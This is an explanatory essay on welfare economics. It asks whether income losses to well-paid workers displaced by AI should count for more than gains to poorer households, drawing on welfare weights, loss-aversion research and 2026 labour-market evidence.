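# Should losses to well-off workers count for more than gains to the poor when AI shifts incomes?

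## The question and the terms it needs

When a new technology does work that people used to do for pay, some of those people lose income, and customers gain because they pay less for the same work. Welfare economics, the part of economics that ranks outcomes for a society as a whole, has studied such trade-offs for about a century. Artificial intelligence complicates the problem because it can do tasks that belong to well-paid office work, so the people who lose income may be richer than many of those who gain, even after their loss. Should a dollar that such a worker loses count for more than a dollar that a poorer person gains, because it is a loss?

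The answer can change how large a productivity gain would justify fast automation. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models two routes to the same final amount of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level on the slow route, and 4.4 years on the fast one. Retraining places are scarce in the model, so displaced workers (people who lose a job, or the market for a skill, because AI does the work) wait longer on the fast route, and the share of them who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. The technology would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2 percent for the fast route to be worth those costs. That threshold counts every dollar equally, and displaced workers, in Levy Yeyati's words, "receive no extra distributional weight". The threshold is proportional to the costs of the transition, so counting those costs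 double would raise it to 14.4 percent. The model does not single out highly paid workers, for whom doubling is harder to justify.

### One case in numbers

Suppose that AI cuts one worker's income from $120,000 to $80,000 a year. It also makes some services cheaper, and the lower prices save $1,000 a year for each of 40 households with incomes of $20,000. In a variant, prices don't change and the whole $40,000 goes to a shareholder with an income of $500,000.

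| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The worker | $120,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 |
| Each of 40 households | $20,000 | $21,000 | +$1,000 |
| Variant: one shareholder instead of the households | $500,000 | $540,000 | +$40,000 |

The example sets the households' total gain equal to the worker's loss so that the evaluation depends on how much each person's dollars count. If the households gained ten times what the worker lost, most methods of evaluation would favour the change, and their differences would be hard to see. The variant keeps the worker's loss the same, so anyone who judges the two versions differently is responding to who gains.

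The case treats cheaper services as income, which is reasonable only for households that already buy those services or would like to. It leaves out tax, although a worker whose pay falls to $80,000 pays less tax than before, so the public budget bears part of the loss. It also assumes that the worker keeps a job. Going from $120,000 to unemployment affects health and wellbeing in ways that the lost pay does not fully explain.

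### Three reasons for giving the loss extra weight

Someone who feels that the worker's $40,000 should count for more than the households' $40,000 could have any of three thoughts in mind.

The concern that the worker may end up badly off is about the income a person ends up with, however they got there. It applies equally to someone who has earned $80,000 for years and someone whose income has just dropped to $80,000. In the case, the worker would still have nearly four times as much as each household.

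Another possible reason to give losses more weight is that a loss may hurt more than an equal gain pleases. This is a claim about people's experience, so evidence can count for or against it. It applies to the rich too, since a shareholder who lost $40,000 would presumably feel the loss, and it matters less over time if people get used to having less.

Or the worker may have a moral claim to the income, having earned it, trained for it, or planned a life around it in good faith. Because the claim depends on this history, it would hold even if the worker did not mind the loss, but not if the $120,000 had come from fraud, however painful the loss.

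In real cases the three tend to occur together, so it is easy to credit one with the force of another. The economists Jimmy Charité, Raymond Fisman and Ilyana Kuziemko ran an experiment that helps to separate hurt from desert. According to *Reference points, loss aversion, and redistribution*, a 2015 article from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, they told participants that a coin flip had given one hypothetical person $15 and another $5, and let the participants move money between the two. Participants who believed that the recipients would learn only their final amounts closed 94 percent of the gap. Those who believed that the recipients had already seen their first amounts, so that the richer one would notice the loss, still closed 77 percent. When scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, replaced the coin flip, the figure fell to 56 percent. So participants gave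 the richer person some protection when the loss would be visible, and more than twice as much when the result looked deserved. The experiment measured how onlookers treat small, imaginary losses, so it cannot settle whether losses really hurt more.

Kobus, Kurek and Parker (2025), in *Ranking Policies Under Loss Aversion and Inequality Aversion*, cite research in which voters' dislike of losses explains why governments protect declining industries. This may predict what governments will do about AI, but it gives no reason to think that the loss itself matters more.

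### Utility, welfare weights and λ

Utility is a measure of how good a person's situation is for that person. Economists usually assume that it rises with income, but by less with each extra dollar, so an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. This pattern, called diminishing marginal utility, is the main argument for counting the households' dollars more heavily than the worker's.

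A welfare weight turns the idea into arithmetic. The economists Saez and Stantcheva define it as the value that society puts on one more dollar of consumption for a given person. Inequality aversion, written η (eta), sets how fast the weight falls as income rises. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the manual that British officials use to appraise public spending, contains this formula:

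welfare weight of a group = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^η, with η = 1.3

With η = 1.3, a group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. With η = 1, the logarithmic case, the weights would be 2 and 0.5. With η = 0, everyone's weight is 1, so distribution doesn't affect the result. There is no agreed value of η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 from different sources, and the Treasury uses 1.0 to compare people now with people in the future but 1.3 to compare rich with poor. The formula works best for small changes, because over a fall as large as a third of someone's pay, the last dollar lost matters more than the first.

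That last point is easy to confuse with loss aversion. If a person earning $50,000 has logarithmic utility, losing $10,000 lowers their utility by about 22 percent more than gaining $10,000 would raise it, because the curve flattens as income rises. For a change of $100, the difference shrinks to 0.2 percent. Loss aversion is a further effect that does not shrink in this way. It means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, and λ (lambda) is the ratio of the two weights. With λ = 2, even a $100 loss counts double. Kobus and colleagues cite estimates of λ of about 2.

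A loss is measured from a reference point, the level of income, pay or standing against which a person judges a change. For the worker it could be last year's $120,000, the $130,000 that a promotion would have brought, or whatever former colleagues now earn, and each gives a different loss. Reference points can also come from outside a person's own history. Reck and Seibold studied German workers whose retirement decisions centre on the official retirement age, a reference point that the government can move.

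Economists often write a person's welfare, in such cases, as the sum of two parts:

V = u(c) + G(c − r)

Here c is what the person has, r is the reference point, u is ordinary utility, and G is a gain-or-loss term that is steeper for losses than for gains. Reference-dependent welfare is the view that G belongs in a measure of how well off someone is, and does not merely describe how people choose. Much of the disagreement about the worker's loss is about whether that view is right.

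### Adding people up, and potential compensation

Utility describes one person, so comparing outcomes for 41 people takes a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes using everyone's incomes or wellbeing. The oldest, from Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, adds up everybody's utility. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) recounts how economists turned against it in the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind," Robbins wrote. That left the Pareto test, which counts a change as an improvement only if it helps someone and harms nobody. The case fails this test, as would nearly any technology that costs even one person income.

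Sen thought that the retreat went too far. We can judge, without an exact scale of feelings, that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, and such rough comparisons are often enough for a decision. It is less clear whether they are enough here, because the 40 small gains add up to the same number of dollars as the one large loss.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks looked for a way to approve changes that leave some people worse off without comparing people's feelings. Under their test of potential compensation, a change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, stresses that these payments are theoretical. Hicks did not hold that reformers must always make them, though he wanted economists to spell out which compensation policies would be appropriate. In one version of the case, the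 households could hand over their entire $40,000 gain and be exactly where they started, and in the other the shareholder could do the same, so the test gives a tie in both versions. This happens because, as Hendren (2020) explains in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, comparing total gains with total losses is mathematically the same as giving everyone a welfare weight of 1.

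In practice, governments compensate people through taxes and benefits, which change how much people work. Hendren estimated from American tax returns for 2012 that a $1 tax cut for people on the highest incomes costs the government only about $0.65, because they respond by earning more and paying more tax. An extra $1 for low earners through tax credits costs about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. Weighting gains and losses by these costs gives people with incomes below about $43,000 a weight above 1 and people with higher incomes a weight below 1. These weights break the tie in favour of the households in the main case and against the shareholder in the variant, without any judgement about need.

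Hendren's main analysis assumes that everyone on the same income gains or loses alike, a limitation that matters for AI. A tax schedule cannot compensate a programmer whose income has just fallen from $120,000 to $80,000 without also paying a dentist who has always earned $80,000. Compensating only the losers requires some other channel, and the test can show that compensation is possible in principle without showing that such a channel exists in practice.

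### What would settle the case

Counting dollars and applying the compensation test do not settle most of the dispute. Evidence on experience can help show whether a $40,000 fall in income hurts more than 40 gains of $1,000 please. The choice of measure will matter, because *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) suggests that people who lose their jobs to AI might feel no worse from day to day while their satisfaction with life and their health decline. Evidence on adaptation can help show how long a loss hurts, which matters because a loss that hurts for a year is much smaller than one that hurts for twenty.

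Facts about feelings don't determine how to trade one person's wellbeing against another's. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more morally the worse off its recipient is, which gives the households' gains more weight than diminishing marginal utility alone does. A social welfare function could instead put a weight on the fall in income itself, as the economist Max Corden's "conservative" version does for any group whose income drops. That weight would favor the worker over the households. Moral claims are a separate consideration, because neither η nor λ reflects how the worker came by the $120,000 or what anyone promised.

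### Who counts as well off

By Hendren's figures, $43,000 was roughly the 60th percentile of American taxpayers' incomes in 2012. That percentile is higher now, but $120,000 is still well above it and $20,000 well below. A family of four on $20,000 has about $14 a day per person, which is poor in the United States but far more than most people in the poorest countries live on.

Changing the comparison group changes the median in HM Treasury's formula, which multiplies every weight by the same factor. The worker's dollars therefore keep the same weight relative to the households' dollars. But the result depends on whose gains and losses are counted. British appraisals count only costs and benefits to UK society, so if AI cut pay in London and made a service cheaper in Lagos, the calculation would include only the pay cut.

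Household size can change the ratio. If the worker's $80,000 supports a family of five, that is $16,000 per person, less than the $21,000 of someone who lives alone. Dividing by the number of people overstates this effect, because people who live together share rent and heating. HM Treasury asks officials to adjust incomes for household composition before applying any weights.

Time also matters. Someone who earns $120,000 for five years and $80,000 for the next 25 averages about $87,000 over a career, which is close to the lower salary. The loss is $40,000 if pay recovers after one year and $1 million, before discounting, if it stays at $80,000 for all 25. The households' incomes also need to be measured over time. A weight based only on a group's current median income is the same for medical students living on $20,000 as for cleaners who will earn that until retirement.

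## Who has lost and who has gained from AI so far

The numerical case assumes that AI cuts the pay of an established, well-paid worker and that poorer households receive the savings. Data up to mid-2026 only partly fit this assumption. The clearest losses are among people in their early twenties whom firms did not hire, and among call-centre staff, many of whom earn little. Employment figures so far show little loss among experienced workers in well-paid jobs. Trials in schools and clinics have found some gains for poor people, but it is unclear how much of the money that firms save reaches customers.

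### Young workers in the United States

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do, and divided them into five groups.

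Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In the data for July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

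Firms adjusted to AI by hiring fewer young people rather than by changing base pay. Young workers left their jobs, willingly or not, less often than in 2022, and the drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Mass layoffs would have made departures rise, or fall less, in the most exposed jobs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

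Whether the people most affected have lost depends on what their income is compared with. A 23-year-old who trained as a programmer and now works in a shop may earn more than they did as a student, but far less than they would have in the career they expected. If only a drop from an income someone has already earned counts as a loss, giving losses extra weight would do nothing for this group and would protect older programmers, who have kept their jobs.

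Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and some of their own checks weaken the case that AI caused the shortfall. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The gap shrinks to about 9 points when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. After further adjustments for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which chance could explain. Young graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the real effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and employment in exposed and unexposed occupations was already diverging at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

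But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it also varies with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group, while employment in the second was flat or rising, with workers over 40 doing slightly better. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern, so AI probably explains some of the shortfall, though nobody has established how much.

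### France and Canada

The French evidence looks much like the American. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France note, that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can do or assist the work than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms also ended fewer contracts, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. The French study is therefore evidence that AI affects young people's entry into work, but not that it affects the number of jobs overall.

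Canada is the better counterexample. A Statistics Canada study, described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026), used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026. Among workers aged 15 to 29 in jobs with low exposure to AI, the hiring rate fell from 4 percent in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3 percent in the six months before August 2026. In jobs that AI could more easily replace, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 percent. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in the exposed jobs. The rate in coding-heavy jobs did fall, from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had passed 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and firms may have hired too many people then. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, also pointed to American tariffs and swings in immigration and population.

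The two results are less contradictory than they look, partly because the Canadian age band includes teenagers, few of whom work in the occupations most exposed to AI. Royer and Tapp, in *The Weakest Link* (2026), found that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, with unemployment above 20 percent for those aged 15 to 19. The Bank of Canada, which compared recent years with 2019, did find that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than others, while rates of leaving or losing a job stayed about equal.

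Across all workers, AI's effect on employment is small or undetectable. The European Central Bank's summary, *AI and the US Labour Market*, describes the effects on total American employment as muted so far. The French treasury (DG Trésor) is more cautious. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that research cannot yet determine the total effect, partly because firms still make only modest use of the technology. It finds that the first redundancies due to AI are mainly in finance and IT, and that some firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

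### Exposure and pay

The idea that AI threatens the well-off comes mostly from studies of exposure, which forecast what the technology could do. *从安全到暴露* ("From Safe to Exposed"), by the French credit insurer Coface, estimates that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, put at risk 29 percent of the task content of engineering and computing jobs, 27 percent of legal, financial and creative work, and 24 percent of management and administration. Industrial robots and earlier software mainly took over routine work in the middle of the pay scale, whereas these jobs tend to go to better-educated and better-paid people. Coface's estimate leaves out changes in demand, new kinds of task and anything that slows adoption. Digital Applied (2026), a business blog, repeats a vendor's figure that the most exposed workers earn about 47 percent more than unexposed ones. This is consistent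 with the direction of Coface's findings, but it is weak support for the exact number.

Exposure is highest in well-paid occupations, but within those occupations the measured losses fall on the most junior workers. A separate Coface paper cites early wage evidence that pay has come under pressure in junior and mid-level exposed roles while senior pay has held steady or risen. The worker whose pay falls from $120,000 to $80,000 is therefore still mostly a forecast. That forecast may prove right, because models are improving quickly and payroll records that end in June 2026 cannot show how later systems will affect senior staff. Firms' expectations are mixed. A Banque de France (2026) note on a euro-area survey reports that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively expect more employment growth, while French firms in another survey expect AI to reduce their employment moderately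 over three years.

### Call centres

Call-centre work comes closer to ordinary displacement, and many of the people who do it are not well off. According to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, worldwide headcount is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 before them, which go back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing.

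People who leave these jobs in middle-income countries rarely move up. Of those who move to a new role, 10.8 percent go into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7 to 13 percent. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

The timing suggests that AI is a cause but doesn't prove it, and other evidence points to growth in the places where the work is cheapest. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a commentary by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that outsourcing in the Philippines is still expanding. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who thinks that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. The Philippine figures cover much more than telephone work.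 World employment could also fall while Philippine employment rises if rich countries cut their own call centres and send part of the remaining work abroad. Some poorer workers would then be gaining from AI at the expense of richer ones, as the case assumes, but through new jobs rather than cheaper services.

The Philippine industry earned about $40 billion in 2025 with about 1.9 million workers, or roughly $21,000 per worker. That revenue has to cover offices, equipment and profit as well as wages, so average pay must be well below that figure. A Manila call-centre agent therefore probably earns less than the $20,000 on which each household in the case lives, although prices in Manila are lower and the household may have several members. By local standards, the agent has a good job. Revelio Labs describes call centres as one of the most reliable routes into formal office work in lower- and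 middle-income countries. It cites an International Labour Organization paper which found that the jobs most open to automation in those countries are disproportionately entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a way into steady work. If AI replaces such a worker, the person who loses is poor by rich-country standards, so extra weight for losses and extra weight for the poor both favour the same person.

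### Gains to people on low incomes

The best-measured gain to poor people so far is in schooling. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a randomised trial in which teachers led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile and more than pupils there typically gain in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, which widened the gaps within classrooms. It will take years to learn whether the higher scores lead to higher incomes.

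A second case comes from health care. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their decisions and others did not. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The two groups of patients did not differ significantly in whether they reported getting better. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study, and the tutor's developer ran the Sierra Leone trial, so independent replication would strengthen both results.

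The numerical case assumes that a household on $20,000 saves $1,000 a year, but neither trial measured such a saving. Better lessons and fewer medical errors may be worth more or less than that to a poor family, and they have no price attached.

### Who keeps the savings

When AI makes work cheaper, a firm can pass the savings to customers through lower prices, to staff through higher pay, or to its owners, after it has paid the AI supplier. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms, surveyed by the Banque de France between February and April 2026, expected larger productivity gains over the next three years but no significant fall in their selling prices. Competition may force prices down anyway, but if the firms are right and pay doesn't rise much, the savings will go largely to owners and AI suppliers. The call-centre operator TP is aiming for €150 to 170 million a year from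 a programme of AI and cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs. It is not known how much of that its clients will claim through cheaper contracts.

According to the US Federal Reserve's wealth accounts, the richest tenth of American households have for years owned close to nine-tenths of the shares that American households hold, while the poorer half have owned only about 1 percent. A commentary in The Globe and Mail argues that investment in AI is driving up share prices and sustaining spending by the rich. These gains reflect hopes of profit and can reverse.

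The split between customers and owners matters as much as any extra weight on losses. If utility is logarithmic and the 40 households and the shareholder divide the $40,000, the gains outweigh the worker's loss when at least 17 percent of the money, about $170 per household, reaches the households. If the worker's loss counts double, the required share rises to about 39 percent. When owners keep nearly everything, the gains fall short of the loss even without extra weight on losses, because a shareholder on $500,000 gets less utility from each dollar than the worker does.

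| Group | Direction so far | Size | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Americans aged 22–25 in exposed occupations | Loss, through jobs not offered | Employment 19% short of keeping pace | Large payroll sample; AI's share uncertain, and the gap about halves after adjusting for education (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) |
| French people aged 21–29 in exposed occupations | Loss, through fewer permanent hires | About 75,000 contracts a year | Measured hiring; AI's share uncertain (Bergeaud and colleagues) |
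| Canadians aged 15–29 | No clear effect of AI | Hiring rate down 0.2 points in exposed jobs, 0.7 points in low-exposure jobs | National surveys; many other shocks at the same time (CityNews) |
| Experienced Americans in exposed occupations | No visible loss | Employment up about 10% at ages 35–49 | Same payroll sample; forecasts of exposure are less reassuring |
| Call-centre staff worldwide | Loss, with growth reported offshore | Headcount 5.3% below its peak | Measured headcount; cause inferred from timing (Revelio Labs) |
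| Pupils in Sierra Leone | Gain, largest for stronger pupils | 0.26 standard deviations in maths | Randomised trial by the tool's developer; no data on income |
| Patients in Nairobi | Fewer errors by clinicians | 16% fewer in diagnosis, 13% in treatment | Large comparison; no significant change in recovery |
| Customers on low incomes | Unknown | No measured saving | Firms' expectations of stable prices, France only (Genre and Parpais) |
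| Shareholders | Probable gain | Unknown | Inferred from stable prices and unequal ownership |

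## Loss aversion and whether it should count as welfare

The idea that losses weigh more than gains came into economics from research on gambling. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. Most people dislike a coin toss that would win or cost them the same sum. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by supposing that people judge outcomes as changes from a reference point and give losses extra weight. They meant this as descriptive analysis, which they later said deals with people's preferences "as they are, not as they should be" (Kahneman and Tversky 1984).

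Anyone who uses λ to evaluate the worker's $40,000 assumes that the extra weight is large, that it carries over from bets to careers, and that it reflects harm to the person who loses. Economists and psychologists dispute all three assumptions.

### The value function

In its simplest form, the value of a change x from the reference point is

v(x) = x for a gain, and v(x) = λx for a loss.

With λ = 2, a person turns down an even bet unless the prize is at least twice the stake.

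Kahneman and Tversky added diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each additional dollar of gain or loss matters less the farther it is from the reference point. In 1992 they estimated both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity. By their estimates, a gain of x is worth x^0.88, and a loss of x is worth −2.25 times x^0.88.

For a large loss, diminishing sensitivity makes the first dollar of the worker's $40,000 hurt most, whereas ordinary utility makes the last dollar hurt most. In the numerical case, if one household's gain of $1,000 scores 1, the 40 gains together score 40, and the 1992 formula gives the worker's loss a score of about −58. The loss outweighs the gains by a factor of 1.45, compared with 2.25 if 40 workers had lost $1,000 each. If λ were below about 1.56, the gains would outweigh the loss. Kahneman and Tversky did not propose adding such scores across people, and the sum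 ignores how poor the households are. Adding the formula's scores also has the awkward implication that it is better to concentrate a loss on one person than to share it out.

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended loss aversion from gambles to choices with certain outcomes, such as swapping one good for another. They assumed that giving something up affects people's preferences more than acquiring it does. The extension is relevant because the worker in the case does not choose a gamble.

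### Expectations as the reference point

Prospect theory left open where the reference point comes from. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that a person's reference point is what they recently expected to have. They assumed these expectations are rational, meaning that people's beliefs match the real odds. In their model, a person who thought several outcomes were possible compares the actual outcome with each of them, in proportion to how likely each one seemed.

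A simplified version, in dollars and with λ = 2, shows how this works for the worker. Falling from $120,000 to $80,000 always costs $40,000 of spending. If the worker had counted on $120,000, the fall also brings a disappointment worth another $40,000, which is why the loss counts double. (Kőszegi and Rabin also include the pleasure of beating expectations, which the simplified version leaves out.)

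| What the worker expected | Disappointment if pay falls to $80,000 | Disappointment if pay stays at $120,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $120,000 for certain | $40,000 | None |
| An even chance of $120,000 or $80,000 | $20,000 | None |
| $80,000 for certain | None | None |

A person can therefore suffer a loss without ever having had the money, like the 23-year-old who trained as a programmer and ended up working in a shop. A worker who has long expected AI to halve the value of their skills loses less than a colleague on the same salary who never thought about it.

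### How large λ is

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) pooled 607 estimates of λ reported between 1992 and 2017. They found a mean of 1.955 and estimated a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Many economists had been using 2.25, the median for 25 graduate students who chose among lotteries with no real money at stake.

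According to Brown and colleagues, half of the estimates lie between 1.34 and 2.38, but they range from 0.04 to above 23. About 94 percent exceed 1. In 85 cases, researchers measured λ for each person and reported both the mean and the median. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so a minority of very loss-averse people pull the mean up, and a typical person's λ is nearer 1.7.

Other ways of pooling give lower figures. An analysis of how consumers choose brands gave 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies. Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 published articles on mixed gambles, which can end in either a gain or a loss, and found an average of 1.31.

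The exact value of λ can change the conclusion only when customers and owners split the money, where the difference between 1.3 and 2 can be decisive. In the main case, with logarithmic utility, the 40 households' gains outweigh the worker's loss by a factor of 4.8 before loss aversion is included. λ would have to exceed 4.8 to reverse that, and few of the pooled estimates are so high. In the variant, the worker's loss already outweighs the shareholder's gain five to one, so adding loss aversion doesn't change which is larger.

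### Doubts about loss aversion

Much of the classic evidence for loss aversion comes from experiments with mugs. In 1990, Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to some participants, who wanted about $7 to part with them, while participants without a mug would pay only about $3. David Gal got the same result as a graduate student in 2003, but he noticed that his participants hardly cared about the mugs. As Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021) recounts, he began to suspect that inertia explained it. Sellers would keep their mugs and buyers their money because doing nothing is easy, even if neither felt strongly about losing anything. *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (Gal and Rucker, 2017) argues that belief in loss aversion has persisted beyond what the evidence supports, and that whether losses or gains matter more depends on the context.

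Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with experiments on a very large sample. The mean λ was above 1 in every study of bets and investments, even for sums of 2 to 7 euros, and above 2.25 in most of them.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022) argue in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses* that the method produced much of this result. In one of Mrkva's studies, participants could accept or reject an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Because all but one of the losses are smaller than the prize, someone who answered at random would have an average λ of 3.47. When Zeif and Yechiam repeated the original bets, only 22.8 percent of participants accepted a coin toss for equal stakes of $6. When they spread the losses evenly around the prize, from $4 to $8, and shuffled the order, 50.7 percent accepted the equal bet and the average λ was 0.92. Across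 five studies with 2,001 participants, they found no loss aversion for small amounts, a λ of 1.16 when losses averaged $40, and 1.54 for amounts such as $100.

They also found support for Gal's suspicion. When participants had to "accept" or "reject" a bet, so that rejecting it left things as they were, λ was 1.00. When they chose between the bet and getting zero, it was 0.84. People could also value a mug more because they owned it while showing no loss aversion in bets.

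The two camps disagree less than they seem to about someone who loses a third of a salary. Zeif and Yechiam find loss aversion once the sums are large enough. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, reviews the sceptics' evidence and likewise concludes that the effect appears mostly when the stakes are material. The dispute is mainly about whether loss aversion is a general law that holds even for very small sums. The sceptics' work does give a reason to prefer a λ nearer 1.5 than 2, although nobody in these experiments stood to lose anything like $40,000.

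### From a coin toss to a career

Rabin showed in 2000 that the flattening of utility as people get richer cannot explain their caution over small bets. Someone who, for that reason, would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Real people do not behave like that, so something else must make them cautious over small bets, and loss aversion is the leading candidate.

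For gains and losses of $40,000, loss aversion is hard to separate from diminishing marginal utility. If a worker on $120,000 had logarithmic utility and no loss aversion, a researcher who assumed that every dollar is worth the same would still estimate λ = 1.41. So a planner who already uses welfare weights like HM Treasury's, and then adds a λ estimated from large stakes without correcting for this, counts diminishing marginal utility twice.

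The experiments also differ in kind from job loss. Brown and colleagues report that 83 percent of the studies used money as the reward, 53 percent took place in a laboratory, and 49 percent recruited from universities. A participant who loses a bet knows the full loss within seconds, while a programmer whose pay drops may have years to get used to it, or years of payments on a mortgage that assumed the old salary. The mortgage makes the drop worse for a reason that has little to do with psychology, since the worker has to take the whole cut out of the few expenses that can still change. Displacement can also take away colleagues, routine and standing, and multiplying the lost pay by a number from a lottery experiment is a poor way to value those losses.

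People's choices between gambles help predict what they will do, but they don't show how badly off a loss would leave them. If workers weigh a possible pay cut one and a half to two times as heavily as an equal rise, they will probably resist automation that puts their pay at risk even when the odds favour them, and they may pay a lot for insurance. A government could use this to forecast opposition or design a wage-insurance scheme.

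### Choosing and feeling

Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choice, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels when it comes. Estimates of λ from bets measure decision utility, which differs from experienced utility whenever people misjudge how they will feel.

Deborah Kermer and colleagues tested whether losses feel as bad as people expect in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006). In two studies, people predicted that losing a gamble would affect their feelings more than winning the same amount. When they actually gambled, losses hurt less than they had predicted, and the imbalance between losses and gains was mostly in the predictions. People had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how long they would dwell on it.

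If that holds generally, someone who would pay $60,000 to avoid losing $40,000 is making a mistake, and a planner who gives the loss extra weight copies the mistake into policy. But later research suggests that loss aversion is not simply a mistake. Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues found that strategies for regulating emotion reduce it, and neuroscientists have linked it to activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. Reck and Seibold, whose work on retirement ages depends on this question, take these results as a sign that the pain of losing is real. Composto, Duncan and colleagues are less convinced. In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, they refer to a lack of clear evidence that loss aversion comes from different emotional reactions to gains and losses.

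Neither side has studied feelings about anything as large as a career. Losing 15 years of training is presumably harder to explain away than losing a few dollars on a coin toss. Dread also complicates Kermer's result, because a worker who wrongly expects to be miserable after losing a job may spend two anxious years before it happens, and that anxiety is an experience too. Surveys that track life satisfaction through real falls in income are better evidence on this question than experiments with bets.

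### When the reference point moves

Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, made some progress without deciding whether loss aversion is a mistake. They asked how a person's welfare changes when the reference point itself changes.

In their model, a person divides an income between a good x, which has a price p, and everything else, y. The person chooses so as to make this sum as large as possible:

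u(x) + y + v(x, r)

As before, u is ordinary utility and r the reference point. In the simplest version, the loss term v is zero if x is at or above r, and Λ(x − r) if x is below it. The number Λ (capital lambda) says how much extra each missing unit weighs. To measure how well off the person really is, a planner uses almost the same sum:

u(x) + y + πv(x, r)

The planner sets π = 1 if loss aversion is a real preference and π = 0 if it is a bias. Reck and Seibold treat this as a value judgement for the planner to make.

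If r falls slightly, a person already below r falls short by less, so the loss term shrinks. Reck and Seibold call this the direct effect. It counts only if π = 1, because otherwise the loss term is not part of welfare.

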